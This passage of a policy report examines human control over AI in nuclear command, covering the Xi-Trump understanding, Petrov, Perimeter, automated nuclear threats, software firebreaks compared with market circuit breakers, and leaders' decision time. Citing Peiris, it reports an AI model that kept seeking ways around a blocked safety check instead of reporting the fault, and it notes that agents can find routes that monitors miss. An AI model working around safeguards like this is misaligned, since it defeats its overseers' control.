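The official Chinese account is much less detailed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. Both governments' summaries of the 2024 meeting, by contrast, included the sentence on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military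 AI*, pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

China hasn't confirmed Bessent's account of the understanding, but that doesn't mean he invented it. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he announced before the trip that the two sides expected to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. The understanding is still weak evidence of what either side would do in a crisis, because one describes it on television and the other only in general terms.

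If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding usefully extends beyond nuclear strikes to other major military actions, including conventional attacks on an enemy's missile launchers, which the 2024 sentence did not cover. Under it, Belmark's general in the Cape Hallam scenario could not leave the attack planned for 02:45 to software. However, the word "involved" is a weakness, because a general would meet that requirement by pressing a button marked "approve".

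### What Petrov saw in 1983

The main precedent for human control comes from September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles.

According to Chatham House, Petrov doubted the report because it seemed unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five missiles, and because he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He decided that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

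Petrov had his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin, and he could see that the report did not fit it. Software that turned the same signals into "attack under way, 94% confidence" and left out the number of missiles would have removed his best reason for doubt.

Petrov's reasoning would not have caught every false alarm. In 1979, an American computer displayed a training tape that showed a large attack, which is what an officer who thought like Petrov would have expected a real one to look like. A warning of five missiles would also be less reassuring today. Acton thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons than to launch its whole arsenal.

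Petrov's case proves that a person can stop a false alarm from a machine, but not how often people do. Petrov became famous for doubting his system, but the Patriot crews who trusted theirs in 2003 were also humans in the loop. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, because his superiors would have had to make their own decision. They might have shared his doubts, though they might have had less reason to if he had told them the attack was real.

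Petrov also departed from the rules when he treated the alarm as false. An armed force that wants to rely on his example would have to train officers to question alarms and protect those who do, which is roughly the opposite of how his superiors treated him.

Petrov's job was to inform launch decisions rather than make them, so a government could replace an officer in his role with software and still keep the promise that Biden and Xi made. Only the broader wordings, such as those of the 2022 statement and the UN resolution, would cover that role.

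### How automatic was Perimeter?

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet Perimeter system as only partly automatic, despite its nickname, Dead Hand. Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not establish a communications link with the top leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike had killed the leaders.

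The machine therefore determined whether an attack had taken place, whether the leaders were out of reach, and who now had the right to launch, leaving the official to decide only whether to launch. This counts as human control under the November 2024 wording, because a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. It fits less well with Russia's 2026 report, which places oversight with the country's "highest military and political leadership", the people whose silence would have triggered the transfer of launch authority.

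The official was much less able than Petrov to question the machine's output. Silence from Moscow could mean that the leaders were dead or that a cable had failed, and the official could not call Moscow to find out which.

The design still has an advantage, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on warning. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter attacks on Washington. Whether such a system makes a crisis safer depends on which mistake is more likely, a leader firing too soon or the system wrongly registering that no leader is left.

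### Approving what nobody can check

At Cape Hallam a person approved every step, and neither country broke any of the pledges. The humans had authority but no independent way to check whether the software was right.

Suppose two countries' warning programs each produce ten false alarms over several years. In one country, the officer sees only the program's output and accepts nine of the ten. In the other, the officer can also check a radar with its own sensors and software, which exposes nine of the ten as false. Nine false alarms reach leaders in the first country and one in the second, though both countries can truthfully report that they keep a human in the loop.

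Human control depends on time as well as information. Chatham House mentions Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, which reportedly has a high error rate and whose operators have reportedly lacked the time to verify its recommendations. Lavender is a conventional system, but nuclear commands also use AI in the work that precedes a decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped interpret "vast data streams". This need not conflict with the American promise to keep a human in the loop for informing the president, but that human will often be reading information that software has already sorted.

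Language models can change their advice when asked the same question again, and an official who reads a single recommendation in a briefing cannot see this. Jensen and colleagues put questions about nuclear crises to eight models, asking each question five times and shuffling the order of the answers. A model chose the same course of action all five times for only 43% of the questions. The test used multiple-choice questions and ordinary commercial models, so it does not measure how a military system would perform. Still, the results suggest that asking a model several times and showing the leader where its answers differ would be a simple check.

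Automation bias makes all of this worse, but even a sceptical officer needs independent evidence and enough time to look at it.

### Nobody has agreed what control means

People in the field say a human is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for their approval, and "on the loop" if the machine goes ahead unless they stop it. If an officer freezes under stress, the launch doesn't happen in the first arrangement but proceeds in the second. Su and colleagues found no shared definition of either phrase, or of "human control" and "meaningful human control", among the states that use them.

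The 2022 statement covers "critical" actions, but no government has fully explained which actions are critical. An American official could consider sorting satellite pictures critical because an error might reach the president, while a French official might consider it clerical work. The meaning of NC3 also differs between countries. In China the term refers mainly to software for command systems, while in the United States it includes the infrastructure for watching and assessing an attack. A joint promise about NC3 could therefore cover American warning sensors but not Chinese ones.

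Diplomats have gone into more detail about conventional autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report summarised states' views that operators should know enough about the weapon and the situation to comply with the law, and should be able to use their own judgement, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and switch the system off. Most of this could be adapted to nuclear warning and planning. However, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement" even for conventional weapons.

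American policy also sets a lower standard for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. For conventional weapons, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human in the loop. That could matter for the Trump-Xi understanding, since most major military actions are conventional. Washington could believe that a commander's general approval of a campaign honoured the understanding, while Beijing expected a person to approve each large strike.

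A pledge that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons does not settle whether someone must be able to recall a weapon after launch. Russia is said to be developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead and steer itself. Even if a person ordered its launch, it might then travel unsupervised.

A better definition would assign human duties to named stages of the process. India offers a starting point because it has publicly described a political council that alone can authorise nuclear use and an executive council that advises it. A government with such a structure could state which official must confirm a warning, what evidence besides the software's output that official must see, and whether they may refuse without punishment. Publishing these rules would reveal very little about targets or codes.

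### Why inspectors could not confirm it

An inspector can count missile silos, but to confirm human control, the inspector would have to read the launch software, check that the version shown is the one in use, and trace every link through which an order could arrive. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow this, because the same knowledge would help an enemy block a launch order or forge one. The state could also change the software after the inspection, as with autonomous drones.

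Procedures would be even harder to inspect, because a manual may require an officer's consent while months of drills teach officers to give it within seconds. Foreign inspectors would learn more from how an armed force treats officers who withhold consent than from the manual, but armed forces do not publish such cases.

Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly tell a standing expert group how they use AI in nuclear command and what safeguards they have adopted. He also wants early-warning AI to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. A physical disconnection is simpler to describe and check than a program's behaviour, though foreign governments would still have to take it largely on trust.

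A country can examine its own safeguards more thoroughly than its rivals can. The United States began a review of its nuclear fail-safes in 2022, and Su and colleagues recommend that any such review include the technical failures of AI models. People with the right clearances can test whether an officer's refusal stops the launch process. Their findings would mostly reassure their own leaders, since rivals would see only a summary.

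### Threats that nobody can call off

The pledges assume that governments want to keep control. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have tested a reason why one might not.

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe. If Russia invaded Estonia and warned Britain to stay out, British leaders could reason that Moscow would not fire, because Britain would fire back. The long tradition of not using nuclear weapons makes the threat even less believable. But this reasoning assumes that a Russian leader can still decide not to launch at the last moment. If Moscow could show that a machine would launch automatically when British troops arrived, British leaders could no longer rely on that assumption.

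The logic fits in one line. Let V be the value to Britain of helping Estonia, C the cost to Britain of a nuclear attack, and p the probability that Russia carries out its threat. Britain has reason to stay out when

p × C > V.

If C is a thousand times V, a probability p above one in a thousand is enough. Automation can raise p without changing anything else.

Schwartz and Horowitz used this Estonian scenario in their experiment. The public sample, described in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), was 800 UK citizens recruited through the survey platform Prolific in September 2023. Everyone read the same basic story. About 400 then read that Russia had made an ordinary nuclear threat, and about 400 that it had made an automated one. The researchers also surveyed members of the British parliament. They report that the automated threat was more credible and made respondents more willing to back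 down.

The researchers chose Britain partly because it makes the test harder. Britain has its own nuclear weapons, so its citizens have more reason than most to think Russia is bluffing. To show why ordinary citizens' answers matter, the researchers cite an earlier study in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. A frightened public would make it easier for a prime minister to give way.

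The result establishes a motive for automating nuclear threats, which is worrying because Perimeter was meant for retaliation, while this threat would protect a conquest. It does not show that the threat would work. Although the two groups of respondents differed, many people in both may have wanted to stand firm. The researchers also told respondents that the system was automated, whereas a real British government would have to judge whether it was. Moscow would have good reason to exaggerate the automation and could keep a hidden off switch. If outsiders cannot confirm that a person is in charge, they also cannot confirm that nobody is, so the verification problem weakens automated threats as well as pledges of human control.

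Besides coercion, a state might automate nuclear launch because its armed forces want to respond at machine speed or because its leaders fear that an enemy will cut them off from their weapons. That fear led some players in Schneider and colleagues' crisis game to automate launch.

### The risk to the country that automates

The main argument against automating a launch is that the system might launch by mistake and bring retaliation on the state that built it. If q is the chance of a mistaken launch, Russia's expected loss is q multiplied by the damage from British and perhaps American retaliation. Even a system that made the threat convincing would not be worth building unless q were extremely small.

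To keep q small, the software would need excellent judgement. It would have to launch if British troops entered Estonia, but not if the movement turned out to be an evacuation of embassy staff, a lost aircraft or a forged report. A human leader can decide to overlook an ambiguous incident. A machine that could do the same would be less frightening, since Britain might hope to avoid triggering a launch.

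Karakaev's remark suggests that at least one senior Russian commander sees the technical problem. Kimball adds that unpredictable behaviour by AI systems is intolerable in nuclear operations, where a few people already hold the authority to launch and may themselves behave irrationally. A government could limit its exposure by switching the system on only during a crisis, but that is when sensors report unusual activity and an error would be hardest to tell from an attack.

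Automation would also close the off-ramp for both sides. Suppose Britain sent troops before learning of the threat, and Russia then wanted to back down. If humans controlled the launch, Russia's leader could back down by doing nothing. With an automated threat, he would have to disable the machine, persuade London that he had done so, and admit to his own public that the threat had failed.

These arguments should persuade a cautious government that feels secure. They are less likely to persuade a leader who is losing a war and expects to lose power or his life as a result. Such a leader may risk the whole country for a better chance of making the enemy stop.

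### Why an unverifiable pledge can still help

A pledge of human control has gaps, but a state cannot easily hide an automated threat behind it, because a machine kept secret cannot coerce anyone. To frighten Britain, Moscow would have to announce the system, which would contradict what Russia told the NPT conference in May 2026. Other governments could see the breach without inspecting any software. China, which has made a similar commitment, would have to decide whether to defend it.

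The pledge can also help officers and legislators oppose risky programmes within their own governments, because they can cite the head of state's promise and, in the United States, a law. Their objections may still fail, but a contractor proposing to automate part of the launch process would have to explain how the proposal is consistent with these commitments.

Chatham House suggests extending the Biden-Xi commitment to all nuclear-armed states, through separate national statements if they cannot agree on a joint one. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry nuclear as well as conventional warheads, so that states could not avoid it by calling a system conventional. Su and colleagues think a ban would be easier to agree on now, while no autonomous nuclear weapon system is believed to be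 in service.

Critics reply that a pledge can do harm if people mistake it for a safeguard. Experts quoted by Su and colleagues say that without supporting benchmarks and governance, such commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety". Kimball calls the principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". His view fits the evidence better, because the pledge discourages a government from boasting of an automatic launch system but does little to improve the information that a human decision-maker receives.

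Human control over nuclear launch is weakest as a firebreak against automation that a state keeps secret because it fears losing its leaders in a first strike. An enemy's statement about human control would not remove that fear. Communications that survive an attack, and a clear order of succession among people who can give or withhold the launch order, would do more to make a new system like the Soviet Perimeter unnecessary.

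## Could automatic stops in military software halt escalation?

The officer who approved the strike on Cape Hallam could have refused it, but saw nothing on the screen that justified refusing. An automated firebreak would have held the strike on the radar until somebody checked it again, whether or not the officer had doubts. Most published descriptions of the idea are only a sentence or two long, and its value depends on details that its supporters have not settled.

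### Where the proposal comes from

An early version of this idea appears in Michael Klare's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020). Acton had urged governments to create barriers to hasty or unintended attacks on an enemy's nuclear command, and Klare proposed a similar approach for AI decision-support systems. He listed it among the measures a state could adopt alone, hoping rivals would follow and eventually sign agreements.

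Klare and Xiaodon Liang made more specific proposals in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). They wanted a person to stand between early-warning systems and the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that no warning could trigger a launch order automatically. They also wanted autonomous weapons to switch themselves off if they lost radio contact with their human controllers.

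In July 2026 Kimball called for "tripwires" or "firebreaks" in advanced command systems that would disallow steps towards nuclear use or escalation "without human approval". He also wanted to keep AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets once a nuclear war had begun. In his September article he asks governments only for technical talks on such firebreaks and independent audits of how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations. He no longer mentions human approval, and the firebreaks would disallow AI-enabled actions "leading to nuclear escalation".

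Under the July wording, a hurried official could approve the action without much scrutiny. The September wording would require software to recognise in advance which actions lead to escalation, when even historians needed decades to work out which line had mattered to China in 1950. A practical stop has to use a cruder limit that a computer can check, such as a location or a number of strikes.

Liang coordinates the Firebreaks project, in which the Arms Control Association and two partners aim to draw up a menu of policies. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds it. According to the European Leadership Network, the partners will assess the policies for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The partners have not yet posted a menu or exercise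 results on their project pages. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a magazine feature by Darryl Scarborough, also calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards".

### A stop for the Cape Hallam strike

None of these proposals specifies a complete stop, but it is possible to sketch one for Arvania's planning program.

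The automatic stop would trigger when a target matched an entry on a protected list. Arvania's nuclear planners would list Belmark's warning radars, command posts and launcher bases. Before any target reached an officer, a small separate program would compare its coordinates with the list and return "clear" or "hold". A spy could try to reconstruct the list by submitting thousands of coordinates, so the program would need to limit and record queries.

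A hold would prevent the planning program from sending that target to any weapon. Strikes on the other 39 targets could go ahead. The hold would never block an order to recall a weapon or cease fire, and it would not apply to shooting down incoming missiles.

Two officers would have to agree to lift the hold, one of them a nuclear planner who could see why the target was on the list. Their permission would cover one target and expire after an hour. Commanders may dislike the two-officer requirement most. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) observes that they have good reason to want safeguards against hackers and forged orders, which protect their own control. They often resist having to get a second person's consent, because it limits what they can do.

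The safe state after a stop depends on the machine. A planning program can drop the target, and a warning program can show officers the sensor readings without its own assessment. Stopping a drone in flight safely is harder. If it cuts its engine when it loses contact, it will come down wherever it is, and General Chauhan's account of the Kirana Hills involves a drone that ran low on fuel in the wrong place. It would be better for a drone that loses contact to fly to a waiting area over the sea, with enough fuel in reserve to get there. Missile defences may have no safe state, since switching them off could let a missile destroy a city.

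The checker should run on separate equipment that the AI cannot alter. *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026) describes an AI model whose routine coding job was blocked when a safety check went offline. The model kept looking for ways around the block instead of reporting the fault. Its developers concluded that it was only trying to finish the job. Instructions that make a language model less likely to escalate may help, but they do not replace a barrier outside the model.

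### Target, place, rate or confidence

A protected target list is only one possible trigger.

| Stop based on | Example rule | Effect in the scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Hold anything on a protected list | Holds the radar | Misses sites nobody has listed |
| Geography | No machine-chosen strikes within 5 km of a nuclear site | Holds the radar and everything near it | Shelters ordinary forces nearby |
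| Rate of fire | Ten targets per officer per hour | Gives the officer six minutes to study the radar | Extra time does not supply the missing file |
| Confidence | Hold any assessment below 90% | Holds Belmark's 78% warning, but probably not the strike | Lets confident errors through |

Geographic stops suit drones and missiles because a weapon can check its own position in flight, even if it has no link to a database. They also put a lot of territory off limits. A zone with a 5 km radius covers about 79 square kilometres, and doubling the radius quadruples the area. A 5 km zone around Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division would also have protected Nur Khan air base.

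Rate limits are the simplest automatic stops to program, and they address the danger that two automated forces will react to each other faster than people can follow. They do not prevent a single badly chosen strike. The American campaign against Iran averaged about 15 targets an hour, so a limit of ten an hour for the whole force would have cut that rate by a third. A limit on how many targets each officer can approve an hour would restrain careless approval, and a commander could raise the total rate by assigning more officers.

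Confidence is the least reliable trigger. Suppose a warning program detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of hours without one. If the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%.

An alarm that is right half the time in a crisis, when the chance of attack is 1 in 100, would be right far less often in calmer periods, when an attack is less likely. A confidence score that ignores this difference could pass a 90% threshold in both cases. Training data could also cause errors. Klare and Liang warn that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might misclassify a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor would be safer than requiring a higher score.

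Even so, confidence stops can limit the AI output that reaches leaders. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) still thinks such output may be a greater danger than giving AI authority over weapons. A target list would not have kept Belmark's 78% figure out of the president's emergency call.

### What a fail-safe review would test

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as independent, periodic examinations meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but the organisation doubts that either assumption still holds. It also says a review team would need expertise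 in both advanced AI and nuclear operations, because the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

To test Arvania's stop, reviewers could add a new radar to the protected list and time how long the checker takes to recognise it. They could jam a drone's radio, feed an old exercise tape into the warning software, or cut the checker's power to see whether targets then pass unchecked. They should also try to lift a hold with one officer's password. An unannounced drill late in a night shift would show whether tired officers read the reason for a hold before lifting it.

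The reviewers would then have to decide how well the stop must perform. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where to use AI in nuclear command, or for comparing it with changes that don't use AI. Two useful measures would be the share of dangerous targets the stop misses and the share of ordinary targets it holds.

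Testing for rare failures takes a long time. If a stop works in all of *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure. They may have to start again when developers change the software. The trials also have to resemble a real crisis, and Shanahan wrote in 2025 that no existing simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a crisis.

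### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges have far more experience with automatic stops. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling on worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two US market regulators later reconstructed what happened in a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

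The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and began trading them among themselves. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the price had dropped by over 5% in less than five minutes.

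At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds to keep prices from cascading further. After trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover.

The pause did not cover the stock exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. Some of the trades were at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at least 60% away from those earlier values.

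A market-wide halt existed in 2010, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it. Under today's rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops US share trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

### Enemies have no exchange

In the 2010 flash crash, a selling program and traders' computers kept reacting to each other's moves, much as two automated forces might. A short pause can break such a loop if the people behind the machines have no reason to continue it. In 2010 many investors thought the falling prices were absurd and were willing to buy. A pause in a war likewise needs someone on each side who wants to use it to de-escalate.

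The Chicago exchange could stop everyone trading E-minis at the same instant, so no trader could gain by continuing to trade there. Even markets have trouble when only one venue stops. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares that afternoon while other exchanges went on trading them, and within weeks regulators introduced coordinated pauses for individual shares. Arvania and Belmark have no regulator above them, so if Arvania's forces stopped firing for 15 minutes, Belmark could use the time to move its guns or attack.

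Whether to stop alone depends on what the stop protects and what it exposes. Let *q* be the chance that the held action would start a nuclear escalation and *H* the harm from it. Let *r* be the chance that the enemy exploits the delay and *L* the resulting loss. Stopping alone makes sense when

*q* × *H* > *r* × *L*.

Arvania might lose a few aircraft if it holds the Cape Hallam strike for an hour, but a nuclear war could kill millions, so even a small *q* justifies the hold. Suspending air defence for an hour makes both *r* and *L* much larger.

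Exchanges can also cancel bad trades, but a missile strike can't be undone. A military stop therefore has to act before the first serious mistake, on less evidence than an exchange has after prices have plunged. It would also have to last longer, because five seconds is enough for trading programs to reset but too short for a president to make a phone call.

Fixed pauses can even prompt people to act sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market shut within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Critics blamed investors who rushed to sell before trading stopped. A commander who expects a compulsory pause may likewise launch missiles before it begins.

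### False alarms, tricks and off switches

Officers will learn to ignore a stop that holds too many ordinary targets. If it wrongly held 5% of targets in a campaign that attacks 360 a day, officers would face 18 false holds daily. If one target in 2,000 were truly dangerous, they would clear about 100 harmless targets for each dangerous one. Many would come to lift holds by habit, just as the Patriot crews had learned to trust their software. Correcting the list regularly would help more than adding another warning box.

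An enemy could also set off the stop on purpose. Belmark might park ordinary missile launchers beside a warning radar, send Arvania's drones false position signals that placed them inside a forbidden zone, or jam their radios. Under Klare and Liang's rule, a powerful jammer could switch off a whole fleet. Sending the drones to a waiting area would preserve them, but Belmark would still gain some time. Arvania could keep its triggers secret to make such tricks harder, but Belmark would then have less reason to believe that the stop existed.

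Pressure to remove an automatic stop would grow if a war went badly. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had once set the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. Whoever is right, commanders have an incentive to weaken safeguards, because they can see the delays a safeguard causes but not a war it prevented.

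Some players in RAND's wargame gave their machines more autonomy to show resolve, and a leader might switch off an automatic stop for the same reason. Governments could require the head of government to sign before anyone switches off a stop, and have the stop turn itself back on after a few hours. A determined leader could keep signing, but would have to take personal responsibility each time.

### Safe steps on a dangerous path

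An automatic stop that checks each action separately can allow every step towards a disaster. Peiris makes this argument about AI safety rules in general, drawing partly on simulated nuclear crises between language models. The rules test whether the next action is acceptable, but not where the series of actions is leading.

Arvania's launcher movements and its strike on the radar might each have passed a separate check, although together they alarmed Belmark.

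A sequence stop could track actions across departments. Arvania might hold any strike on a sensor for 12 hours after moving nuclear launchers, or require a minister's approval after the second attack on command sites in a day. This would need only a shared log and a few rules, but the nuclear and conventional staffs would have to share more information than usual.

Peiris points out that existing monitors depend on designers mapping the dangerous routes in advance, but an AI agent can find one nobody anticipated. A log can catch familiar combinations such as Arvania's, but it will miss new ones and cannot include what Belmark's software is about to infer. Limiting how many systems one agent can reach would reduce the damage from an unforeseen route. Torges recommends this kind of containment for military AI so that one compromised system cannot bring down most of a force.

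### Which stops can a state adopt alone?

A state can adopt stops that delay its own optional attacks without any other state's agreement. These include a protected target list, forbidden zones for its drones, a limit on how many targets one officer may approve, and a human link between warning and launch systems. It can also run fail-safe reviews in secret. Arvania would benefit from delaying the Cape Hallam strike even if Belmark never learned why the radar had not been hit.

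Both sides must agree to any pause that stops them both from fighting, and to any rule that leaves one side open to attack. Klare gave priority to binding bans on cyber and missile attacks against nuclear command, and to measures against drone swarms that hunt missile submarines and mobile launchers. Rules for encounters between forces also need an agreement, because they work only if both crews follow them.

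A mutual pause needs a trigger that both governments can see. They might agree that if either loses a missile-warning radar, both will hold off on further strikes against sensors and nuclear launchers for 30 minutes while their leaders talk. Each could watch for violations without inspecting the other's software. But either government could falsely report a lost radar to gain half an hour, so the rule would have to cover only radars whose destruction satellites could confirm.

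Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear questions. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026 without a successor, so a detailed pact on wartime pauses seems unlikely any time soon.

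A state that adopts its own stops first could still tell its rivals which kinds of site the stops protect. If Arvania had done so and then destroyed the radar because of an error in its list, Belmark's president would have had one reason to consider that the strike was a mistake. The announcement alone would have been weak evidence, but Arvania's president could have referred to it when the two leaders spoke and explained why the stop had failed.

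## Can leaders be given more time to decide?

A software hold could have kept Arvania's missile away from Cape Hallam for an hour, but a president who hears that enemy missiles are already in the air has no such option. To fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, the president must decide within minutes. The surest way to gain time is to remove the need to fire before the warheads arrive.

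### Half an hour from Russia, minutes from a submarine

American planners adopted launch on warning gradually. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that launching on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The option became part of the national war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

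*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the procedure minute by minute for a missile fired from Russia. The last column below applies Blair's timings to a missile fired at Washington from a submarine near the American coast, assuming a 12-minute flight.

| Step | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
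| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| President and advisers join a conference | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| Radar detects the missile | 10–15 | Within minutes of launch |
| Last moment to decide | 17 | 9 |
| Pentagon sends the launch order | 18–20 | 10–12 |
| First warheads land | 27–30 | 12 |

In the Russian case, the president has about seven minutes to decide after the briefing. Crews then take until minute 22 to check the order and prepare their missiles, and launching the salvo takes another five minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch. Advisers may not help much. Blair notes that some fail to join the call in time and that the others only listen unless the president asks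 for their views.

In the submarine case, the president has no time left to decide. The Pentagon needs about three minutes to confirm the president's identity and send the order, so the decision is due just as the briefing begins. Stealthy cruise missiles launched from a submarine could be even worse, since Blair thinks warning sensors would probably not detect them before they hit.

AI could barely speed up detection, because satellites already detect a missile's exhaust within a minute. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, concluded that in a large attack even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes to the president's decision time. Software could shorten the assessment between minutes 1 and 4, help prepare the briefing, and format the launch order. It would help less with the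 five minutes it may take to get the president and advisers on the line.

If AI made the assessment instantaneous, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven to decide how to respond to Russian missiles. But for at least the first three of those minutes, the only evidence would come from satellites, because the missiles would not yet be within radar range. Faster software cannot provide independent evidence from radar any sooner.

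### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. Months of tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

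Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response to the false alarm in a memo to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the display did not fit a real attack. It showed over 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, officers had conclusively judged the attack false. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had also taken off without him aboard.

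A well-known story about the November alarm may be about the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that the warning was false. That hour fits the June alarm much better, because the November alarm came shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

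That one began at about 2:26 a.m., when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, according to Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the rest of the sequence. The count quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first display, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing until minute 12, when it displayed 200 submarine-launched missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

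The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and never showed an attack. Its staff could not see what their computer was sending to the other posts.

Direct data from the satellites and radars again showed that the warning was false. Officers at every command post concluded this within minutes, but they did not close the emergency conference until minute 32, by which time real missiles from Russia would have landed. Three days later, engineers found the fault by running the system in the same configuration, which produced another false warning. Bomber crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert, although NORAD had dismissed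 the warning at once.

NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and installed a screen showing what it was transmitting. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

Chambers and colleagues find it reassuring that officers have identified every false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. That is a good record, but officers achieved it with working sensors and no war under way. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that defence officials might have been jumpier if relations with Moscow had been worse, or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm. In 1979 and 1980 the radars detected nothing, which was evidence that no missiles were coming. Belmark has just lost the radar at Cape Hallam, so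 it lacks that evidence for the north.

### Waiting until warheads land

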